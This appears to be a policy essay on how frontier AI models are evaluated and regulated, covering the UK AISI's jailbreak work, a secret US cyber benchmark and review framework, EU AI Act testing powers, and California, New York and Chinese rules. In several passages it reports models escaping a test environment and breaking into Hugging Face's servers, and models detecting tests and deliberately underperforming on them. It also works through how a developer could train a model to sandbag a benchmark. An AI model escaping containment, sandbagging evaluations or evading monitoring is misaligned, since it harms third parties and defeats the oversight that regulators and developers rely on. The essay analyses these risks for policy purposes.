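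A more serious difficulty is that the work takes weeks of scarce experts' time. Automation can help with attacks on safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation helps much less with trials, which need human participants and sometimes a laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by an organiser of the Active Site trial, argues that the main shortage is talent, especially people who can run the operation, rather than money.

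Trials also take too long to inform decisions about releasing a model. Active Site's laboratory work lasted eight weeks, longer than the 30-day limit in the federal order, and the results appeared six months later. GovAI's essay proposes running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks predict real effects. That seems the best use of trials, because officials could rely on quick tests for individual models and adjust how they read the scores as trial results came in.

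### Why passing proves less than failing

When red-teamers defeat a safeguard, they prove that someone can. When they fail, the safeguard may be sound, or they may have missed a way through. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness, and that a team would find it 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

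But a starting probability of 50% is too optimistic. In its report on models released up to October 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If officials start at 95%, the same failed search lowers the probability only to about 88%. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how a search can miss a serious attack. The team first concluded that the flaws were harmless, and would have missed the attack if it had stopped there.

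Capability tests and uplift studies can miss a real ability if the prompts are poor or there are too few participants. Models may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform in it, which weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. Alarming results can still mislead, because a jailbreak may extract an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests does not by itself measure the risk.

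## The secret test and voluntary review in the United States

Outsiders can check much of AISI's work on hacking because the institute publishes descriptions of its cyber ranges and models' scores on them. The corresponding American test is classified. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to build the test and to design a voluntary programme for examining the most capable models before release. The government has published neither the test nor the programme's rules.

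### What the order provides

The text in the Federal Register assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codebreaking, hacking and electronic eavesdropping. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments must consult the White House (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST).

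Section 3(a) directs them to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on biological weapons but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below it.

The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. NIST and the Treasury help build the test but are not on this second list, so they have no guaranteed say in the decision.

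The Director's exact role is less clear than most accounts suggest. The drafters told the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gave "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, this covers setting the threshold but does not specify who applies it to each model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that the Director decides which systems meet the threshold. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interpreted the Director's power as deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Defense One's reading is the most practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold, but the text does not confirm it.

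Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the two can choose together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies might help to obtain covered models.

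The 30 days in the order end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen before public release. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 31 October, the government could have it from 1 October, and the company might not offer it to everyone until December. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases. It also sets no minimum for the government's review, so a company could offer three days and still take part.

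Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A company can therefore release a model that scored above the threshold, or decline to submit a model at all. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must run the benchmark whether or not they consent. In practice, however, the NSA cannot test a model before release unless someone gives it the model, so it may have to wait until the model is on sale.

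The clause on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force the suspension of two Anthropic models. Developers might reasonably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, even calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

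Section 5 also states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, and the order provides no procedure for contesting a designation. This is tolerable while a designation leads only to a request for early access, but it would be a serious gap if another law, an insurer or a government contract came to depend on the designation.

### What is known of the framework

The best evidence that the framework exists as a finished document is an index of withheld records that the government gave the campaign group Protect Democracy in October. One entry is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

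Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people. One of them, a White House official, confirmed on 3 August that the administration had met its deadline, but would not describe the result. The official said the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

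White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Nobody has published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to do.

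The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several unnamed sources briefed on those meetings. The sources said the framework defines a "covered frontier model" as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The evidence is strongest for the exclusion of open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) and Defense One both reported that the White House had told major developers about the exclusion, though both may rely on the same briefings. A day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open-weight models.

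The two undefined terms matter because they don't obviously match the order. The order calls for a measured threshold of hacking ability, while "state-of-the-art" sounds like a relative one. Suppose the classified cut-off is 50% on some set of tasks, the leading model scores 80% and a rival's new model scores 60%. The rival's model is over the cut-off but well behind the leader, so it might be covered by the order but not by the framework.

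"National security risk" could also cover more than hacking. If it includes biological weapons, the framework applies to models that the benchmark was not designed to identify. Officials may have settled both points in the classified threshold, and a company in doubt can ask. But a developer that the White House did not invite has no text to help it decide whether to ask.

Axios' sources also said that the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and that employees' access would be limited during the 30 days. Axios did not specify whose employees. Limiting government staff's access would protect the company's secrets, but limiting the access of the company's own staff might force its engineers to stop work on a model they were about to release.

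Strict security makes sense either way, because a thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model would have a hacking tool that defenders had not yet seen. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and safeguards against insiders who misuse their access.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible, according to people familiar with the discussions. The government then tests something close to what customers will get. Tests of an earlier version can mislead, as AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview show.

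But reviewing a nearly finished model leaves little time to fix problems, and danger can arise long before release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent that incident. A benchmark of hacking ability might have shown that the models could carry out such an attack, but not that they would do so unasked.

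### Which models the government has reviewed

No official source has named a covered frontier model. As of August, the White House had not identified the models likely to qualify or explained when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

At the end of that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". Defense One noted that Kosiba did not name any company or say whether one had supplied an unreleased system. Access could also mean buying a model through a company's ordinary service or running a copy inside a government network, neither of which would involve a review before release.

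The index of withheld records is better evidence that the programme has been used in some form. It lists 28 records dated from 25 June to 17 September, made up of emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI laboratories. The government says they identify trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to "a covered model", so officials had evidently treated at least one model as covered.

The earliest record predates the framework by five weeks. In late June the government was deciding which organisations could regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI was negotiating a similar limit on its own newest models. Some of the emails may concern those cases rather than a review under the framework. The emails from August and September are more likely to concern the framework, but the index does not link them to any named model, and a list of trusted partners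 does not show that the NSA had run its benchmark.

The NSA's use of a model is not evidence of a designation either. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The public knows much more about models outside the programme. NIST has announced assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after Trump signed the order.

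### The arguments for and against secrecy

Debate about secrecy often treats the test and the programme as one thing, although the order treats them differently.

| | Benchmark and threshold | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the order | Section 3(a) | Section 3(b) |
| Purpose | Measure hacking ability and decide which models count as covered | Set out how developers submit models and how trusted partners get access |
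| Classified by the order | Yes | No |
| Known to | The agencies, with developers and researchers told "as appropriate" | The agencies and a select group of companies |

The administration has not published a full defence of its position. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and a framework that is still changing. Defenders could also argue that developers could train for a published test, that publishing a threshold would reveal what the government fears, and that companies share more in private.

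The first of these additions is sound within limits. A developer wanting to avoid designation could train its model to do badly on published tasks. Suppose the cut-off is 50 tasks out of 100 and the model can solve 60. If the developer trains it to fail 11 of those 60, it scores 49 and escapes designation, while its ability to attack anything outside the test is almost unchanged. Accidental leaks of the tasks inflate scores instead, so the government might designate a model without good reason.

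Both problems are reasons to hide the tasks. The government could still publish how many tasks there are, what kinds of system they involve, how it scores them and how much computing power a model may use. The limit on computing power matters a great deal, because a model given too little can fail at tasks it could otherwise do. The government could also release old tasks after replacing them. NIST already runs a testing platform with private data and public rules.

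The worry about revealing the threshold depends on how specific it is. An attacker would learn which systems officials consider weak from a cut-off such as "breaks into a water company's control system within two hours". The test tasks might also draw on unpatched software flaws or on methods that the NSA itself uses.

A general description would reveal much less. OpenAI has already published a general threshold for hacking, and AISI reports which simulated attacks each model can finish. A foreign intelligence service can also run its own tests on any model it can buy. Keeping the general level secret therefore hides little from a capable adversary and makes planning harder for developers. Axios reported that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were building would be covered.

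The case for privacy is strongest for the information companies hand over. A developer that submits an unreleased model exposes its weights, its launch plans and perhaps its customers, and it would submit less if competitors could see this information. The government says it drew the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Publishing the partner lists could also help thieves, since each partner has early access to a powerful hacking tool.

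The rules for handling such material can still be public, just as the law on bank inspections is public even though a bank's records are confidential. Confidential tests can also be described publicly afterwards, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed with their accounts of the 2025 tests. The government could publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners without naming the partners.

The weakest argument against publishing the framework is that it will change. Governments and companies regularly publish documents they expect to revise, such as NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks and Anthropic's much-revised policy. A dated version of the framework would show companies what applied at the time and let outsiders see what had changed.

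Secrecy also has drawbacks. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company refused early access cannot find out why. The group also says secrecy hinders safety research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But researchers working on remedies cannot tell whether the federal review tests for the same behaviour, or whether their remedies conflict with what the government asks of developers.

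Several critics accept part of the case for secrecy. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The arguments for secrecy justify hiding the tasks, the companies' submissions and perhaps the exact cut-off, but not how the program works. If the seven-page framework includes any of these details, officials could black out those passages and publish the rest.

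### The fight over the records

The dispute began with CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre. In May the administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations, Defense One (2026) reported. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

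Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In his view, published findings helped other researchers, and CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

The later reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show that any pause was partial. But those models' weights were public, so CAISI had no developer's secrets to protect and no unreleased product to discuss. The reports therefore reveal little about whether CAISI can still publish what it learns from American companies.

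On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies to produce the framework's full text and related records within 20 business days under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)). That month a group of senators also wrote to the administration, calling for a public framework based on a statute and requesting an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). An unclassified text with a classified annex would also suit the framework.

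Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the procedures, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis. It did not seek the classified benchmark or the threshold. It asked for a fast ruling because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may bring another round of decisions under rules that outsiders cannot read. An ordinary lawsuit would end only after those decisions had been made.

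Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) overstates its case when it claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives the executive branch no such power, and the June action against Anthropic used a different law. The claim could still be true of how the programme works in practice, if companies feel unable to refuse. The text of the framework would help to settle that, which is a good reason to release it.

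Eight days after the lawsuit, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to the president. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operation. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress to write its own rules without seeing it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that pressure had grown since the attack on Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

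Disclosure briefly looked possible. On 15 September Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had responded to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records. He wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In a court filing dated the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record.

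The refusal came on 30 October, despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. It found no part that it could reasonably separate and release. Its reply on the four categories came to this:

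- For the text of the framework, it listed the seven-page document of 31 July.
- For the trusted partners, it listed the 28 emails and letters, which fill 46 pages.
- For the legal authority, it listed a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May.
- For the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order, it listed no record.

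The answer on legal authority is odd. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and, according to the index, includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government may believe that a voluntary programme needs no specific statute, since officials can generally ask companies for help. If so, it could say that without releasing any legal advice.

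The government relied on four exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The first protects national security, and the letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This exemption applies only to properly classified material, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document since then, or part of it may repeat the classified threshold. The second possibility would explain some deletions, but not why the government withheld all seven pages.

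Another exemption depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. It fits emails based on customer lists better than it fits rules that officials wrote. The exemption for confidential business information also fits the emails better, and the government claimed it only for them. The last exemption covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It is a natural ground for withholding a draft order, but a weaker one for withholding a finished framework that White House staff had already gone through with outside companies.

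Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November. A judge could test the claim that no part of the framework can be separated out and released by inspecting it in private, and could order the release of some passages.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Even if the benchmark has to stay secret, someone other than the NSA could check it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives the final determination to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes.

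Three departments build the test together, and the Director has to consult other officials. But those officials have no veto, and all of them work for the same administration. The people who make the benchmark also interpret its results, so they may carry a bad assumption from one into the other.

The faulty prompt in AISI's July tests shows that good laboratories make such mistakes. Outsiders could learn from the mistake because AISI published an account of it. A similar fault in a classified test might make a capable model look weak for months.

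The NSA also has an interest in the result, because it wants to use the models. Under a related national security directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies must form close partnerships with AI companies and make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. Each designation lets the government ask for early access to another model. An agency in that position might set the threshold low, and it might prefer to keep quiet about a model's best hacking techniques if it hoped to use them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

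Few organisations know as much as the NSA about how real attacks on well-defended networks work, which is where AISI's simulations are weakest. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. The NSA's expertise is a good argument for having it write tasks and test models, but doesn't show that it should also be the only judge of its own test.

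### The proposal for outside assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are non-profit or university-run bodies that do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a national security centre at MITRE and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies building the benchmark.

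Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it.

How much this would help depends on how differently the assessors think. Suppose the NSA's own checks catch 60% of the faults in its test. If an assessor catches 60% of those that remain, 16% of the original faults get through:

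0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

If the assessor has the same training and makes the same assumptions, it might catch only 20% of the remaining faults, and 32% would get through:

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The proposal's main weakness is that the centres are much less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department would appoint them, and the NSA is part of that department. The working relationships that would let them start quickly could also make them reluctant to tell an important client that its test is poor. An assessor that also reported to Congress or NIST would be freer to disagree.

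Liu acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. Time and security are probably bigger problems than money. If an assessor needed ten days with each model, the NSA would have only 20 days left in a 30-day review, unless the developer submitted its model earlier. Each additional organisation with access to unreleased weights and classified tasks also gives thieves another target.

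The government could avoid much of the delay by having assessors examine the benchmark itself. They would check each new version for faulty tasks, unsuitable computing budgets and a badly placed cut-off, then repeat a sample of the NSA's tests to see whether the results matched. Only the sampled models would need a second review. A developer that disputed its designation could also request one, a form of appeal that the order does not provide.

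Liu also recommends that NIST, consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A criterion might cover any company that runs part of the power grid and can keep a model secure. A small utility could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the rule it thought it had met. Publishing the criteria would add no time to the review of a model and would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so the government could adopt this recommendation even if it rejected outside assessors.

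## Rules under which developers test and regulators check

Under the American order, the government runs the test and developers choose whether to take part. The European Union, California and New York instead require any company that trains a large enough model to assess its dangers and report what it finds. Officials can then question the report, but only European officials can also demand access to the model and test it themselves.

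### The European duties before release

The process starts when a developer learns that a model will pass the compute threshold and notifies the Commission. Article 55 of the AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not name any tests or passing scores.

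Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in another adequate way.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The Commission's list of signatories at the time included no Chinese developer.

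A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which applies to all its most advanced models. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers, when the company will test, what protections it will add at each tier and who is responsible. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

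During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before release, it fully assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code requires testers to try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. It suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

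The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, lists the access they should get, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company may go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

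The other exception lets a developer rely on an earlier evaluation when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through the full process. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model that is better at hacking but no better at biology would need outside evaluators only for hacking.

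This exception saves scarce experts' time, but it depends on benchmarks that are still hard enough to show a difference between the two models. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, though AISI's experience suggests that even good ones can become too easy within months.

The last document before release is the Model Report, in which the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report also describes the tests and includes samples of the model's answers and any outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office must have it by release day. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version on that day and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the office may receive the complete evidence three weeks after the model's release. The AI Office does not approve the report, and the developer does not have to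 wait for a reply.

### The AI Office's own tests

Commission officials who doubt a report can request the developer's documentation, and anything else they need to judge compliance, under Article 91 of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the first in a series of escalating powers. The next, under Article 92, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives.

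The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model for only two reasons. One is to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the documents are not enough to tell. The other is to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Before demanding access, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

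Article 92 mentions access through an ordinary software connection and to source code. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, go much further. Officials can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state as it works, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also set minimum speeds, so that a company can't grant access but make the model too slow to test.

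Officials can even make the company stop logging their activity. A developer could learn the test questions from the logs, then train its next model on them or prepare a defence before the office had finished. The American framework reportedly provides for detailed logs of government access, which protects the developer's secrets but makes the test less secret.

The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with the developer under investigation, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This makes it less likely that an expert will be lenient with a client, but many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that make them. Such contracts do not automatically exclude a candidate, so officials have some room to weigh expertise against independence. Developers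 can object to an expert in writing.

### The first four months of enforcement

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, called the office's approach during that first year very cooperative.

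The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

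By then the AI Office was dealing with a more urgent matter. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

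According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, no evaluation under Article 92 had become public. The Commission prepared for such evaluations in 2025 by inviting bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

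The July incidents may be a poor first case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and legal experts doubt that it covers what happened. According to Stanciuc, the Commission would probably argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it. If the companies win the argument, the AI Office will be able to act on dangerous tests only after a developer has released the model.

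### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights. They must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to cover only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A large developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the published documents if they explain the deletions and keep the full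 version for five years.

The state does not test the model before release, and nobody in the state government has to read the report. The law also sets no minimum standard for the assessment. The Attorney General can pursue a company that breaks its own framework, but would find it much harder to act against one that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially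 higher catastrophic risk. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which is not known to have hurt anyone, would be covered only if it met the conditions on deception.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, imposes much the same duties to publish but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could build up the expertise to question a weak assessment, though it will not test models before release either.

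### China's filing tests

China also has developers test their own models, but mainly to check the content of the models' output. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration. National Technical Committee 260 set detailed requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

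Under the 2024 requirements, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. Assessors put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every question about Chinese history or politics.

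These are mostly tests of safeguards and tendencies. A model that could take over a power company's network might pass if it gave acceptable answers, and a much weaker model might fail for discussing the Tiananmen Square protests. But unlike the European and American laws, the system sets numerical pass marks, which make a result easy to check, and bars a company from launching its service to the public until it has completed the filing.

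### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a cloud company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans its first frontier model. On 1 February 2027 its engineers settle on a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the European Code and intends to release the model in Europe and California on 1 September.

| When | Document | Rules | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 February | Notice that the model will pass the compute threshold | EU | AI Office |
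| From the start of training | Frontier AI framework | California | Anyone, on the company's website |
| Within four weeks of the notice | Safety and Security Framework | EU | AI Office |
| During training | Results of lighter tests at trigger points | EU | Company staff, and the AI Office if it asks |
| Normally every three months | Summary of risks from internal use | California | Office of Emergency Services |
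| By 1 September | Model Report, with outside evaluators' reports | EU | AI Office |
| By 1 September | Transparency report | California | Anyone, on the company's website |
| By 1 September | Technical documentation | EU | AI Office if it asks, and in part companies that build on the model |
| By 1 September | Summary of training data | EU | Anyone |

The company can use the same tests for the Model Report and the transparency report, which reduces the work of complying with both laws. The Model Report shows EU officials how the company ran each test and includes samples of the model's output. The transparency report gives California officials and the public only a summary. The European public may see even less, because the Code calls for a public summary of the Model Report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

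In October the model breaks into a supplier's servers while doing routine work on the company's own network, but nobody is hurt. Under the European Code, the company should send the AI Office a first report within five days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, the company may not have to report anything unless the model deceived it in the way the law describes.

The company's second model is a cheaper version that scores slightly lower on every relevant benchmark. In Europe it may qualify as similarly safe, which would let the company skip the outside evaluators. In California the company needs a new transparency report if the second model also took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

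### Developers marking their own work

In both places the main evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the model. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk describes the letter in the same newsletter).

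Defenders of the arrangement reply that developers know their models best, because they have the training records, can test early versions, and can tune a model to bring out an ability that outsiders might miss. AISI's trouble with faulty tools and prompts shows how easily a tester can underrate a model. These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but they don't show that developers should also judge whether the results are reassuring. A company's staff may know which test would produce an alarming score and be under pressure not to run it before a launch.

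Another reply is that companies can be punished for lying. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, and the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These rules probably deter companies from inventing results, particularly since employees can report them, and the AI Office has a confidential tool for such reports.

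A developer can run a weak test without lying about it, however. If it set a low token limit on a test like AISI's simulated company network, it could truthfully report that its model had failed every time. A specialist would see the problem if the developer disclosed the limit, but a reader without technical training might not. Punishing false statements therefore works only if someone competent reads the reports closely.

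The remaining argument is that governments do not have enough staff to run the tests themselves. Figures for the AI Office are small and hard to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times report that the safety unit had only about 40. If all 38 had joined the original 36, there would have been 74, so either most of the recruits had not arrived or the reports describe overlapping teams.

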